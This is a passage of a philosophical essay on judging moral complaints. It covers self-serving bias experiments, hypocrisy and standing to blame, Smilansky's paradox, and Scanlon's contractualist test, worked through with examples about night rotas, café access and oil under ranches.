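No two cases are exactly alike, so anyone who wants to escape the test can find some difference between them. A woman might object to a men-only business club but swim at a women-only session at the local pool. A critic points out that both exclude people because of their sex. She answers that club members make deals there, so women who are excluded lose work, while a man turned away from the pool can swim an hour later. The critic insists that sex is the only feature that counts. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether the cases are alike, so comparing her two verdicts won't settle the argument.

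Step 5 helps a little. Her answer implies that a women-only business network would also be wrong if it shut men out of contracts. If she defends the network, she needs a further reason, perhaps that men have plenty of other ways to find clients. She may be right, but an inquirer can ask whether she cared about that reason before it helped her.

Self-interest can also influence which cases people choose to compare. Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to compare its district with others that supported its position. The study wasn't an experiment, and negotiators may choose a comparison as a tactic without believing in it.

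People also disagree about whether the past is relevant. In bargaining experiments where one person had previously gained at the other's expense, the loser tended to think the earlier loss called for compensation, while the winner tended to think it had no bearing on the new negotiation. Their views of a fair deal were closer when their earlier gains and losses had been against other people.

An inquirer can reduce these effects by asking complainants to list the relevant features before they see the next case, or by asking people with no stake to make the list. But someone still has to judge whether each feature is morally relevant. Slaveholders would have listed descent in advance, and so would many of their neighbours who owned no slaves.

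### The lawsuit experiments

Several experiments show that people's judgments of fairness shift towards whatever pays them. In the best known, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both knew they had the same material, and that a Texas judge had used it to decide how much to award, if anything. They predicted the judge's award, said what settlement they thought fair, and tried to reach an agreement.

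Participants playing the motorcyclist predicted higher awards than those playing the driver, and they thought higher settlements were fair. The further apart the two sides were, the less likely they were to settle. The predictions are especially useful evidence because the judge made only one award, so the two groups could not both be right on average, and neither had information that the other lacked.

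In a 1995 version, some participants learned their role before reading the testimony and others only afterwards. Pairs who learned afterwards settled more often. They had read the testimony without a side to favour, like people in the veil-of-ignorance experiments who choose before they learn their position. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. People who know their role seem to give more weight to the evidence on their own side as they read.

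Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer lab. Pairs who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well the new data fit each of two hypotheses, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis that role knowledge has no effect. The researchers still count the replication as a success, partly because participants' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for all of the effect they did find. That seems a generous verdict on the settlement result. The new data fit the idea that people read evidence in their own favour, but cast doubt on whether learning one's role early does much to prevent a settlement.

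The bias also affects people who argue for someone else. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found lawyers and law students make self-serving judgments of fairness when they take on a client. A disinterested complainant like Chloe could therefore start to see the facts Ana's way once she agrees to speak for her.

### Typists and Checkers

The lawsuit experiments are mostly about how people read evidence. In *Equity or equality?*, DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues (2014) tested whether people also change their moral principles. Participants worked online in pairs to transcribe text for a cash reward. The Typist transcribed three paragraphs and the Checker transcribed one of them. If their versions matched, they earned the reward and the Typist chose how to divide it. The Typist could split it equally or take 75 per cent, in proportion to the work.

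Typists rated the proportional split as fairer and more moral, and Checkers said the same of the equal split. When people rated the splits both before and after learning their roles, their ratings moved within minutes towards whichever split paid them more.

The Statesman, Stony Brook University's student newspaper, reports how often Typists took the larger share. In the first experiment, which had 90 participants, 81 per cent did. In the second, where participants rated the rules before learning their roles, 72 per cent did. In the third, both partners transcribed a single paragraph, so the Typist had no extra work to justify a larger share, and only 22 per cent took it. Typists in that experiment also no longer shifted their moral judgments in their own favour.

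The third experiment suggests that many people will take a larger share only when they have a respectable reason for it. Both rules in the first two experiments are respectable. An equal split is a common way to treat partners, and paying people for the work they do is at least as common. Participants seem to have adopted whichever rule served their interests. A self-interested complainant is therefore hard to identify from the principle alone, since the principle may be a good one.

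### Does anyone keep to one rule?

DeScioli and colleagues compared the average judgments of people in different roles. Ubeda (2010), in *The Consistency of Fairness Rules*, followed individuals through several cases, which is closer to what the consistency test requires. She had 60 students at Oxford play 20 rounds, each with a new randomly chosen partner. Each round, players unscrambled up to ten words and earned four tokens for each. Each player then had an even chance of losing half of those earnings. Both partners privately said how they would divide the combined total, and at the end the computer picked one round and one decision for each pair to pay out.

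Ubeda compared the decisions with three rules of fairness. Under the egalitarian rule, the partners split the total equally. Under the rule she calls liberal egalitarian, they divide it in proportion to the words each solved, so nobody suffers for bad luck alone. Under the libertarian rule, each keeps what their own words were worth after any loss. The rules often lead to different divisions. The table shows a player's share under each rule for three invented rounds.

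| Own words | Partner's words | Who had bad luck | Total | Egalitarian share | Liberal egalitarian share | Libertarian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | the player | 28 | 14 | **16.8** | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | the partner | 32 | 16 | 19.2 | **24** |
| 4 | 6 | the player | 32 | **16** | 12.8 | 8 |

A player who wanted as much as possible while always having a principle to cite would use a different rule in each of these rounds. In any single round, nobody could distinguish that player from someone who sincerely believed in the rule used in it.

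In the first round of the real experiment, 5 of the 60 decisions fitted the liberal egalitarian rule and 7 fitted the libertarian one. But over all 20 rounds, no participant followed either rule consistently. The participants who were consistent either split the money equally or took all of it. The rest were significantly more likely to pick the rule that paid them the most in that round.

Many players failed the consistency test, including some whose choice in any given round could be defended on a decent principle. Some of those who passed were selfish every time. About 43 per cent of all 1,200 decisions were to keep everything. A consistently selfish player is hardly a better judge of fairness than one who wavers between equal shares and reward for effort.

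Self-interest doesn't always have this effect. Ubeda notes that in an earlier experiment with a similar set of rules, people showed no tendency to endorse the rule that benefited them most. In *Egocentric Fairness Perception*, people dividing a sum of money kept 64 per cent on average when they had contributed more than their partner and 46 per cent when they had contributed less. They moved towards rewarding contribution when it helped them and towards an equal split when it didn't, but the larger contributors still kept less than their contribution would have justified.

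In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, richer and poorer players had to pay for something together and were asked what would be fair. Among the poorer players, 23 per cent gave answers in which the rich paid proportionately more, compared with 7 per cent of the richer players. The richer players were about twice as likely as the poorer ones to prefer a rule under which the rich paid proportionately less. But roughly six in ten answers in each group favoured equal proportions, and players' wealth had no detectable effect on the share of its money they thought each side should contribute.

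### When the other side does it

Loyalty to a group can change a person's verdict, just as money can. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed participants a video of a demonstration. They told half of them that the protesters were outside a clinic, demonstrating against abortion, and the other half that the protesters were outside a campus military recruitment centre, demonstrating against the ban on openly gay soldiers. Participants then said whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened passers-by.

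People who heard the same description but had opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about what the protesters had done. So did people who shared an outlook but heard different descriptions. Everyone had seen the same video, so the difference came from what they thought the protest was about.

The consistency test has trouble detecting this kind of bias. Both groups could sincerely hold that protesters may shout but must not block the way, and each would apply that rule correctly to the other protest, given the facts as they saw them. An inquirer would find nothing wrong with their principle and would have to look at the video. Something similar may happen in arguments about redistribution. In *Self-serving Bias in Redistribution Choices*, Amasino, Pace and van der Weele list several possible reasons why people with higher incomes support less of it. Self-interest is one, but the rich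 and poor may also have different beliefs about how much success depends on hard work.

People who reverse their verdicts may not know they are doing it, so an inconsistent complainant is not necessarily lying. In *Coalitional Bargaining over Fairness*, Kubinski (2016) had groups vote on how to divide a reward between two roles with competing interests. The thesis tested whether self-interested moral judgments came from unconscious self-deception or deliberate strategy, and found evidence consistent with both.

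### Does self-interest distort moral belief?

The experiments might seem to justify discounting any moral belief that benefits the person who holds it. Many philosophers rely on a rule like this. Some use it against people who think morality doesn't require them to give most of their money to the global poor, since the well-off have an obvious reason to want that to be true.

In *When does self-interest distort moral belief?*, Smyth (2023) argues against the filter. His main counterexample is a woman who has long put up with a violent partner because she half believes that a man has the right to control her. After a particularly bad attack, she feels an overwhelming need to get away and flees. Safe among friends, she realises that he had no right to do this to her. Her belief is true, and she would not have reached it without a strong interest in her own safety. On the filter, her belief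 is distorted and gives her no justification, which Smyth thinks is absurd.

A defender of the filter could say that a victim of abuse is justified only once she sees that nobody has the right to abuse anyone. Smyth replies that the victim would learn more by generalising, but that it is bizarre to say she knows nothing until she does. So a complainant may know that someone has wronged her before she can state a general rule or compare her case with others. An inquirer can help her do both and shouldn't treat a slow answer as a sign that she has no case.

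Smyth adds that many moral philosophers, including Plato, Aristotle and Mencius, held that living rightly is good for the person who does it. If any of them is right, it would be odd for concern with one's own good always to distort moral beliefs. He also argues that impartial morality often grows out of self-interest. People who rose up against slavery or colonial rule usually began with anger at their own situation, and their victories helped to establish rights for everyone.

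Smyth still wants to explain why a chief executive's belief that he deserves an enormous fortune is suspect. He proposes a narrower filter for beliefs that support a *relative social advantage*, meaning that one person is better off than another. Such a belief is unjustified to the extent that the person holds it because they enjoy that advantage, or can see that they would. The executive's belief fails if the pleasure of being rich mainly explains it. The woman's belief passes because it gives her no advantage over anybody. The beliefs of the leaders of a slave revolt also pass, provided the leaders don't intend to become masters.

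On a hospital ward, the filter would count against Ben but not against Ana. Ben's belief that he should keep his light rota favors keeping his advantage over his colleagues, and he holds it because he has that advantage. Ana may believe in equal nights because she is tired of working double, but equal nights would not leave her better off than the others.

### How far the experiments answer Smyth

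The experiments show that self-interest can change moral judgments, and the lawsuit experiments show that it can make them less accurate. If motorcyclists and drivers read the same testimony and predict different awards, their roles caused the difference, and at least one group is wrong. A careful inquirer should take this bias seriously even when the complainant is plainly honest.

But the researchers assigned roles at random and gave both sides the same information. This is a good way to isolate bias, but it deliberately removes what makes the victim's stake valuable in Smyth's example. A motorcyclist in the laboratory has never had an accident. The woman in Smyth's example knows things about her partner's violence that nobody else does, just as the shipyard workers with asbestosis were the first to feel short of breath. Her suffering also gives her a reason to think hard about whether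 he is entitled to inflict it, a question that people with nothing at stake may never examine.

Self-interest can lead a person to ask a question, and it can also bias their answer. Ana counts the night shifts because she is tired, but the number she arrives at depends on the rota. Ben's self-interest biases his answer if it leads him to leave out weeks when he had no nights. An inquirer has little reason to worry about the first kind of influence and plenty of reason to worry about the second, although one person's complaint may involve both.

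Smyth's filter gives an unclear answer for DeScioli and colleagues' participants. A Typist who comes to favour the proportional split does so because it gives her three times as much as the Checker, so her belief looks distorted. A Checker's belief in equal shares seems undistorted, because equal pay is not an advantage. Yet the Checker did a third of the typing for the same pay, which a Typist might well call an advantage. The experiment gives no reason to trust either of them more than the other, since both shifted towards the rule that paid them more. To apply the filter, an inquirer must first decide whether to measure advantage by total pay or by pay for the work done, and the two partners disagree about that.

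Applying the filter can also require facts that nobody has. Smyth asks whether it discredits the belief that people may put themselves and their families first. He thinks not, because everyone could enjoy that freedom at once. But if Marxist critics are right that a society organised around private interests always produces severe inequality, the belief would support an advantage after all. Smyth considers it unresolved whether they are right. He also expects to find out what explains a belief by studying how power works in a society, which a hospital manager hearing a complaint about the rota doesn't have time to do.

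### The hypocrite's complaint

A hypocrite, who condemns others for things he also does, is an especially annoying kind of inconsistent complainant. Suppose a factory owner complains that a rival upstream is dumping waste in the river, though his own factory has dumped the same waste for years. A chemist who tests the water upstream will find the same pollution whoever made the complaint, and the people downstream have the same reason to want it stopped.

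The philosopher R. Jay Wallace gives an influential explanation of what is wrong with the owner's blame in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). Wallace argues that blaming someone involves more than judging that they did wrong. It also means feeling resentment or indignation towards them, which exposes them to disapproval that everyone has an interest in avoiding. People who blame others for breaking a moral demand commit themselves to examining their own conduct by the same demand. The hypocrite doesn't examine his own conduct and shields himself from the disapproval he directs at others, although he has done the same thing.

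Wallace concludes that the hypocrite treats his own interest in escaping blame as more important than that of the people he blames, which conflicts with the idea that people have equal moral standing. This explains why they find his blame insulting even when they know they are guilty. It also explains why an apology helps. Once the factory owner has admitted his own dumping and stopped it, he can criticise his rival without claiming an exemption. Someone who often falls short of a standard but blames himself for it is not a hypocrite in this sense.

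Wallace's argument concerns blame, but a moral complaint usually includes more than blame. The owner may also want his rival to stop, or to pay for cleaning the river. The rival can fairly answer the owner's indignation by pointing out his hypocrisy, but that doesn't answer his request for cleaner water. One objection is that the argument may show that hypocritical blame is wrong without showing that the hypocrite has lost the *right* to blame, since people sometimes have a right to do what they ought not to do. The difference matters little to an inquirer, because either way the owner's conduct is not evidence of what his rival put in the river.

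It also matters who the hypocrite is speaking for. Civilians killed by an enemy's bombs were wronged even if their own government bombs civilians too. They may never have taken part in their government's bombing or supported it. Many people will dismiss the government's complaint as hypocritical, but somebody else can complain for the victims.

### Smilansky's paradox

A hypocrite's complaint is harder to assess when he is the victim. For example, can a professional burglar complain if he comes home to find that other burglars have taken everything he owns?

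One answer is that a burglar can't complain when he is burgled, because he has acted as if people may take what they like, and now someone has treated him by that rule. The other answer is that the rule against burglary protects everybody, including people who break it. If his own crimes cancelled his protection, anyone could rob him without doing wrong, which seems false. It seems even more clearly false that a torturer's crimes would make it acceptable to torture him, because torture is wrong whoever the victim is.

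In *The Paradox of Moral Complaint* (2006), the philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that these answers come from two intuitively compelling conceptions of moral complaint. On the first, moral agents are something like legislators, whose conduct sets rules for others as well as themselves, which limits what they can reasonably complain about. On the second, the central moral constraints are inviolable, so anyone can complain when somebody breaks them. Smilansky thinks that in such cases morality seems both to require that complaint be possible and to rule it out.

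Separating the merit of a complaint from the complainant's standing to make it removes part of the difficulty. The burglary was wrong, so a complaint about it has merit and the police or a neighbour can press it, though the burglar is badly placed to criticise others over property. On this reading, the two conceptions answer different questions, and a person can accept both.

That conclusion may be too hasty, because a burglary wrongs the householder in particular, as well as breaking a rule that everyone has an interest in. If he can't complain, it is unclear how the burglary wronged *him*. Rawls's account of the two egoists has the same problem, since it leaves the deceived egoist with no complaint of his own.

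One possible solution is to distinguish reproaching someone from asking them to stop or to put things right. The burglar can reasonably ask for his television back. The torturer's victims may find his indignation hard to listen to, but they should not want anyone to ignore him if he begs his captors to stop. Someone persuaded by the paradox could reply that even asking for the television back appeals to a rule that the burglar ignores whenever he steals. He does ignore it, but the rule doesn't depend on his respect for it. The drawback of this solution is that the burglar keeps his claim but loses reproach, one of the normal ways of expressing it.

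### What an inconsistency shows

If a complainant judges like cases differently, either at least one of the verdicts is mistaken or the complainant has stated the principle badly. An inquirer can ask what relevant feature distinguishes the cases. If the complainant can't name one, the inquirer has reason to give less weight to the complainant's confidence and to their opinion about what is fair.

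Whether the inconsistency also makes the complaint less likely to be valid depends on how common it is among people who are in the right. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office receives 100 complaints, half of them valid, and finds inconsistencies in 25 of the 50 people with valid complaints and 35 of the 50 with invalid ones. Of the 60 inconsistent complainants, 25 have a valid complaint. That is about 42 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent for all complainants, and an office that dismissed all 60 would lose half of its valid complaints. Since so many of Ubeda's players switched rules when doing so earned them money, real inconsistencies are probably common among people in the right as well.

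The drop would be larger if the complaint rested on the complainant's word alone. The protest video suggests that people's loyalties can change what they report seeing, so an inquirer should look for another witness when the complainant's reports favour one side every time. If no other evidence exists, the inquirer may have to leave the question open, because doubting the only witness doesn't show that nothing happened.

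We should be similarly cautious about treating consistency as evidence that a complaint is valid. The players who took all the money in every round were consistent, and so was the nurse who worked through his own flu. Ana's manager can count the night shifts whatever Ana thinks about Christmas. If she turns out to be inconsistent, the manager may need to look at the Christmas rota as well.

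## Could others reasonably reject the rule?

Two people can hold opposing general rules and each apply their own consistently. A café owner may think that no business should have to alter its building for a customer, and he would still think so if he used a wheelchair. A wheelchair user may think that any café open to the public should be accessible to wheelchair users, and she would accept that rule if she owned a café. Since neither has a double standard, deciding between the rules requires comparing how each would affect the people who live under it.

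The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon made this kind of comparison the basis of a moral theory, called contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines people looking for rules that everyone could live by, who know the relevant facts, are under no pressure, and all want to agree. On his view, an act is wrong if every set of rules that none of them could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry points out that the test is what people *could* reasonably reject, whether or not anyone does. Torture would be wrong even if no victim ever objected, and ten thousand letters against a rule would not show that anyone could reasonably reject it.

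Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains why Scanlon speaks of rejecting rules instead of accepting them. Some people are self-sacrificing enough to accept a rule that treats them badly because it benefits others. A nurse might reasonably agree to work every Christmas so that her colleagues can be with their children. But she could also reasonably refuse, so her generosity doesn't justify a hospital rule that makes her do it.

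### The test step by step

An inquirer can apply Scanlon's idea to a complaint in four steps:

1. State the principle behind the complaint, along with the realistic alternatives.
2. For each principle, list the positions people would occupy under it and the burdens of each position.
3. Find the strongest objection that any one person would have to each principle, and compare these objections one against another.
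4. Reject a principle if someone's objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to one of the alternatives.

In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment at a television station has fallen on a man called Jones during the World Cup final and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching. Jones can object that a rule to keep broadcasting leaves him in severe pain. The worst complaint any viewer could make about a rule to stop is missing fifteen minutes of football. Jones's objection is stronger, so the staff should free him. The size of the audience makes no difference, because no single viewer suffers everyone's disappointment.

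The second step is about principles because a general rule has effects that a single act lacks. In *Contractualism and Justification* (2021), Scanlon says that having to help someone once is different from having to stand ready to help whenever the need arises. People also want to be left alone and to have some assurance that they will be.

The night rota shows why we should compare how people fare under each principle rather than how much they would lose from a change. Moving from favouritism to equal sharing would give Ben 2.7 more nights a month and spare each colleague only 0.3 of a night, so he has by far the most to lose. But his loss has no special weight if the old rota is not the baseline. Under favouritism some nurses work 6 nights, while under equal sharing nobody works more than 5.7.

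That is a small difference, but Ben's colleagues also object that they work extra nights only because the manager likes Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which the grass in a park survives as long as at least 90 per cent of people keep off it. One possible rule lets the members of a privileged racial minority walk on the grass and keeps everybody else off. A visitor from outside the minority can reject this rule even if the alternative she prefers keeps everyone off, which gains her nothing. According to the entry, she objects to the disrespect of treating race as a ground for handing out privileges, though she might look envious because she would end a pleasure that does her no harm.

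### Generic reasons

Scanlon counts only objections that rest on what he calls *generic reasons*, which people have because of their situation, whatever their tastes. Suikkanen's examples include physical harm, poverty, ill health, a lack of free choice, and being unable to trust other people. Anyone who can't get through a café's door has a generic reason to want another way in, but a customer's objection that ramps are ugly doesn't count because it rests only on taste.

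Many generic reasons are self-interested. The wheelchair user objects because she can't get in, and the owner objects because he would have to pay. This doesn't count against either objection under Scanlon's test, which can't work unless people say how a rule would affect them. An objection's weight comes from the objector's position, so it stays the same whether the objector is selfish or generous.

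Generic reasons also apply when the person affected is indifferent. Even if the wheelchair user dislikes coffee, people in her position still have a strong reason to want access. The nurse who works through flu doesn't mind doing so, but people with flu have a generic reason to rest, and patients have one to avoid infection.

An inquirer who measured objections by strength of feeling would reward people for caring intensely about small things. *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall's review of Scanlon's essays, discusses an early version of this point, Scanlon's 1975 argument that if preferences decide how much an interest counts, people with expensive tastes or exaggerated concerns can "hold up" everyone else. Suppose a regular customer loves the café's old doorstep so much that a ramp would upset him more than exclusion upsets the wheelchair user. If strength of feeling decided the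 matter, the step would stay. People who knew this would also have a reason to become, or at least sound, more upset.

It isn't always obvious how specifically to describe a position. "Café owner" is too broad because it leaves out whether the building has room for a ramp, which affects what a rule would do to anyone who owned it. "Café owner who hates builders" is too narrow because it includes one person's feelings. Religious obligations are harder to place. A woman whose religion requires her to cover her hair has a reason that most of her neighbours lack, but it is more than a personal taste. If the law bans head coverings, an inquirer can describe her position as that of someone who must disobey either the law or her religion. People of many faiths could be in that position, and it would be bad for any of them.

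### Reasonable and rational

Economists commonly call a person rational if they pursue their own ends effectively. Reasonable people, in Scanlon's sense, also want rules that others could not reasonably reject, so they take other people's objections into account. In his essay for Stepanians, Scanlon defines a claim about reasonableness as a claim about what someone has sufficient reason to do, given a limited range of considerations. For rejecting a rule, those considerations include how it would affect the person objecting, how the alternatives would affect others, and everyone's reasons to reach an agreement.

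Suppose the owner of the only café in a seaside village could easily afford a ramp, but threatens to close unless the council drops its access rule. The council needs the café for the tourist trade, so the threat will probably work and may be rational. But it gives a wheelchair user no reason to think her exclusion fair, and the agreement Scanlon has in mind must be unforced. An owner who really would go bankrupt may say almost the same words, "if you make me do this, I'll have to close", but he is describing a burden the rule would place on him. The council needs to see the accounts to tell the two cases apart.

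The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this difference to two traditions. In the tradition that began with Thomas Hobbes, self-interested people bargain for as much as they can get and justify themselves to others when doing so is useful. In Scanlon's theory, people want to justify themselves to others for its own sake. They withdraw an objection when they see someone else has a more pressing one.

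The people in Scanlon's test also know who they are. Rawls's 1958 procedure relied on people's uncertainty about their future, which does little to restrain a nurse who will always have her certificate. If she applies Scanlon's test honestly, knowing her position doesn't help her, because her uncertified colleagues' objections count even if she is sure she will never share them.

### Steps at the café door

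In an invented example, 25 of a town's 40 cafés have steps at the door. Farah, who uses a wheelchair, complains that she can't get into them and asks the council to require step-free access.

Gus owns one of the 25, and the café earns him £30,000 a year. A ramp would cost him £1,500 once, which is £150 a year over ten years, or 0.5% of his income. If he passed this on to customers and sold 25,000 cups of coffee a year, each cup would cost 0.6p more. Farah's exclusion lasts as long as the step does. Under a rule that lets every café keep its steps, she can't join her colleagues for lunch at most of the places they go, and she has to check the door before agreeing to meet anyone. Her objection to that rule is clearly stronger than his to paying for the ramp.

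Hana's café is up a narrow flight of stairs, and another café in the town has the same problem. Each would need a lift costing £80,000. Hana earns £20,000 a year and no bank will lend her the money, so a strict rule would close her café and she would lose her living. Farah couldn't have lunch there whether the council enforced the strict rule or exempted Hana, so the exemption would leave her no worse off in this respect.

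The council can now compare three principles:

| Principle | Farah | Gus | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafés may keep their steps | Can't get into 25 of 40 cafés | No cost | No cost |
| Every café must become step-free, whatever it costs | Can get into every café that stays open | Pays £1,500 | **Loses her living** |
| Every café must become step-free unless the cost would close it | Can't get into 2 of 40 cafés | Pays £1,500 | No cost |

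Farah can reasonably reject the principle that cafés may keep their steps, and Hana can reasonably reject the strict principle. The principle with an exemption leaves Farah unable to enter two cafés and Gus £1,500 poorer, but every alternative imposes a worse burden on someone. So Farah has a valid complaint against Gus and most of the other owners, though not every remedy she might seek would be justified.

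Hana's objection would be weaker if she had signed her lease after the council announced the rule. Scanlon thinks the force of an objection depends partly on whether the person had a chance to avoid the burden. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, city officials have to move hazardous waste. They fence off the site and warn everyone to stay indoors. One resident, made curious by the warnings, climbs the fence and damages her lungs. If the officials did enough to let people protect themselves, they didn't wrong her. Likewise, if Hana had known about the rule before signing, she could have looked for premises at street level.

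Many real cases fall between Gus and Hana. Suppose a ramp would cost another owner £15,000, half a year's income. An inquirer then knows which burdens to compare but has no common measure for money and access to cafés. Scanlon has come to doubt that reasons have a strength we can measure independently and then compare. In the essay for Stepanians, he says that calling a reason stronger or weaker than another only means that it would or would not be sufficient when the two conflict. So the third step of the test takes judgment, and fair-minded inquirers may disagree about this owner.

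### Is the test circular?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common objection to contractualism is that it is redundant. Critics argue that anyone can reasonably reject a rule because it allows people to do wrong. We would then have to know which acts are wrong before we could use the test, so we wouldn't need it.

In *Saving Scanlon*, Ridge (2001) replies that the critics have misunderstood which reasons count. On Scanlon's view, grounds for rejecting a rule must be *agent-relative*, meaning that they refer to the person who has them. "It would leave me in pain" is agent-relative, but "It would be wrong" is not, because it counts equally for everyone and doesn't mention what happens to the speaker. The encyclopedia similarly replies that wrongness isn't something that happens to a person, so nobody can offer it as a burden. A conclusion about wrongness follows from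 comparing people's burdens.

This reply keeps the word "wrong" out of the objections, but ideas of right and wrong may still influence how we weigh them. Gibbard (2003), in *Reasons to Reject Allowing*, illustrates this worry with settlers who divide up land for ranching. The division is fair and nobody could reasonably reject it. Then the settlers find oil, worth far more than the cattle, under some of the ranches. Those with oil say that it goes with their land. The others say that nobody had oil in mind when they divided the land, so everyone should share it.

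Each side has an agent-relative objection, since each would be poorer under the other's rule. Suppose there are ten ranches and £10 million worth of oil lies under two of them. If the settlers share it, everyone gets £1 million. If they don't, two get £5 million each and eight get nothing. Comparing how people fare under each rule seems to favour sharing. But the two lucky ranchers will say that sharing takes away something they own, whereas not sharing only denies the others a windfall. To weigh these objections, we have to know whether the oil belongs to the two ranchers, which is what the settlers are arguing about. Gibbard worries that the test then only returns us to the question it was supposed to answer.

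Gibbard thinks Scanlon uses "reasonable" in two senses. Sometimes a reasonable choice is one that is well supported by a certain range of reasons, such as those that come from other people's interests. In that sense the word needn't have any moral content, but Gibbard thinks Scanlon's theory then starts to look like ordinary bargaining theory. At other times, being unreasonable means being less accommodating than one *should* be, so calling someone unreasonable is already a moral judgment. Gibbard quotes Scanlon's statement in his 1998 book that a claim about reasonable rejection has moral content, and wants to know what that content is.

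Scanlon has not settled how much moral content claims about reasonableness have. In the essay for Stepanians, he says he assumed that these claims concern the strength of people's reasons and don't rely on concepts such as right or obligation, but adds that this may be a mistake. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) calls the question one of the main problems for his theory and writes, "I am continuing to struggle with this problem."

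Darwall raises a related difficulty. A utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, might say that it is unreasonable to reject a rule that maximises happiness, and so tell Jones to put up with the shocks. Darwall argues that she can't say this within Scanlon's theory because the theory assumes that people have an equal standing to demand justifications from one another. That is a moral assumption, and the test doesn't prove it. However, people who make moral complaints are already demanding a justification, so they can hardly object to an inquirer who assumes that they are entitled to one.

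The circularity seems to cause much more trouble for some complaints than for others. We can see that being unable to enter 25 cafés is worse than paying £1,500 once without first deciding whether the steps are wrong. Gus could try to make his case more like the ranchers' by saying that he owns the building and may keep any doorstep he likes. But a property right that includes turning away wheelchair users is itself a rule that needs justification, and Farah has the same objection to it. The ranchers' case is harder because the two sides disagree only about who owns the oil.

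### Complaints on behalf of something else

Gibbard's other worry concerns people who object to something that doesn't affect them. Suppose someone refuses to accept any rule that allows bear-baiting, in which dogs attack a chained bear. His refusal seems reasonable, so such a rule ought to fail Scanlon's test. But Scanlon excludes this objection because he counts only personal reasons, which concern how a rule would affect the person objecting. Gibbard thinks that Scanlon's contractual apparatus doesn't explain this restriction, and that Scanlon therefore has to add that people must object *on their own behalf*.

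Scanlon answers that his theory covers only the part of morality about what people owe to each other. He agrees that animal pain gives us reasons to act, and that there would be something wrong with filling the Grand Canyon with rubbish even if nobody wanted to visit it. But those reasons don't come from the claim of a person who could reject a rule.

An inquirer should therefore check who is complaining and on whose behalf. Chloe can present Ana's objection to the night rota, because the objection belongs to Ana. Someone who complains about bear-baiting or rubbish in the Grand Canyon has no objection of his own in Scanlon's sense, but an inquirer who rejected the complaint on that ground would be applying the test to a case it was not meant to cover.

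Parfit argues in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* that the restriction to personal objections is a problem even for complaints about people. He imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. The selfish policy is slightly better for people now but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. Because the choice would change who meets whom and when they have children, the people alive by then under the selfish policy would not have existed under the other one. Their lives are still worth living, so the selfish policy isn't worse for them or for anyone else. No one has a personal objection to it, though Parfit thinks it may well be wrong. He recommends also letting people reject a rule on the grounds that it would make things go worse. This would allow a complaint today about damage to the climate of the 2150s, but objections would no longer have to come from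 a person with something at stake.

### Adding objections together

In the television case it seems right to ignore the number of viewers, but the number of people affected sometimes seems to matter a great deal. Parfit supposes that Jack and many other people are 25 years old and have medical conditions that will kill them at 30. Their doctors can treat Jack so that he lives to 70 while the others die at 30, or treat everyone so that they all live to 35. Jack would gain 40 years from the first treatment, and each of the others would gain 5 from the second. If the doctors compare individual objections, Jack's is the strongest, and they must treat him alone even if there are a million other patients. Parfit says this is clearly false, and he thinks treating everyone would be better even with only six or seven others.

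Parfit thinks Scanlon misdiagnosed what was wrong with utilitarianism. In his view, utilitarians are right to add up benefits to different people but wrong to ignore how those benefits are distributed. He changes the case so that the others will live to 70 anyway, and the doctors can either give them 5 more years or let Jack live to 70. Now it is fairly plausible that the doctors should help Jack rather than eight, twelve or twenty others. Parfit thinks this is because Jack would otherwise be much worse off than the others. So he suggests letting groups combine their objections while giving more weight to the objections of people who are worse off.

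Scanlon had already accepted that the number of people affected can sometimes matter. If a lifeguard can save five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another, each of the six has the same objection to being left to drown. But each of the five can add that tossing a coin would treat her as though she weren't there, since the lifeguard would also toss a coin if there were one swimmer on each rock. Suikkanen explains that Scanlon extended this argument to harms of roughly equal seriousness, perhaps including death and permanent paralysis. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument works.

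In the essay for Stepanians, Scanlon goes further and says that his reasoning for excluding numbers was "too hasty". He now distinguishes between having a ground for rejecting a rule and being reasonable in rejecting it. Suppose a rescuer can save either 5 people or 20. Someone among the 5 has a personal ground for rejecting the rule "save the greater number", because she would die. But it may be unreasonable for her to reject the rule when so many others have equally strong reasons to favor it. Each objection still comes from one person, but the number of people on the other side helps determine whether her rejection is reasonable.

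The ban on adding up different people's objections is also less severe than it first appears, because one rule can burden the same person many times. Suppose the town's 20,000 households split the £160,000 cost of the two lifts. Each would pay £8, which seems a trivial objection beside Farah's. But a principle of paying for every improvement of this kind might cost each household £8 fifty times a year. Each household could then object to paying £400 a year, without adding up different people's losses. And if the money could instead buy a hoist for someone who can't get out of bed, that person would have a much stronger objection to spending it on café lifts than any taxpayer has.

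### Complaints about bad luck

Some people complain because a rule that seemed good for everyone turned out badly for them. Suikkanen describes two ways to assess their objections. The *ex post* approach is to look at what happened to each person. The *ex ante* approach is to look at the risk each person faced when people adopted the rule.

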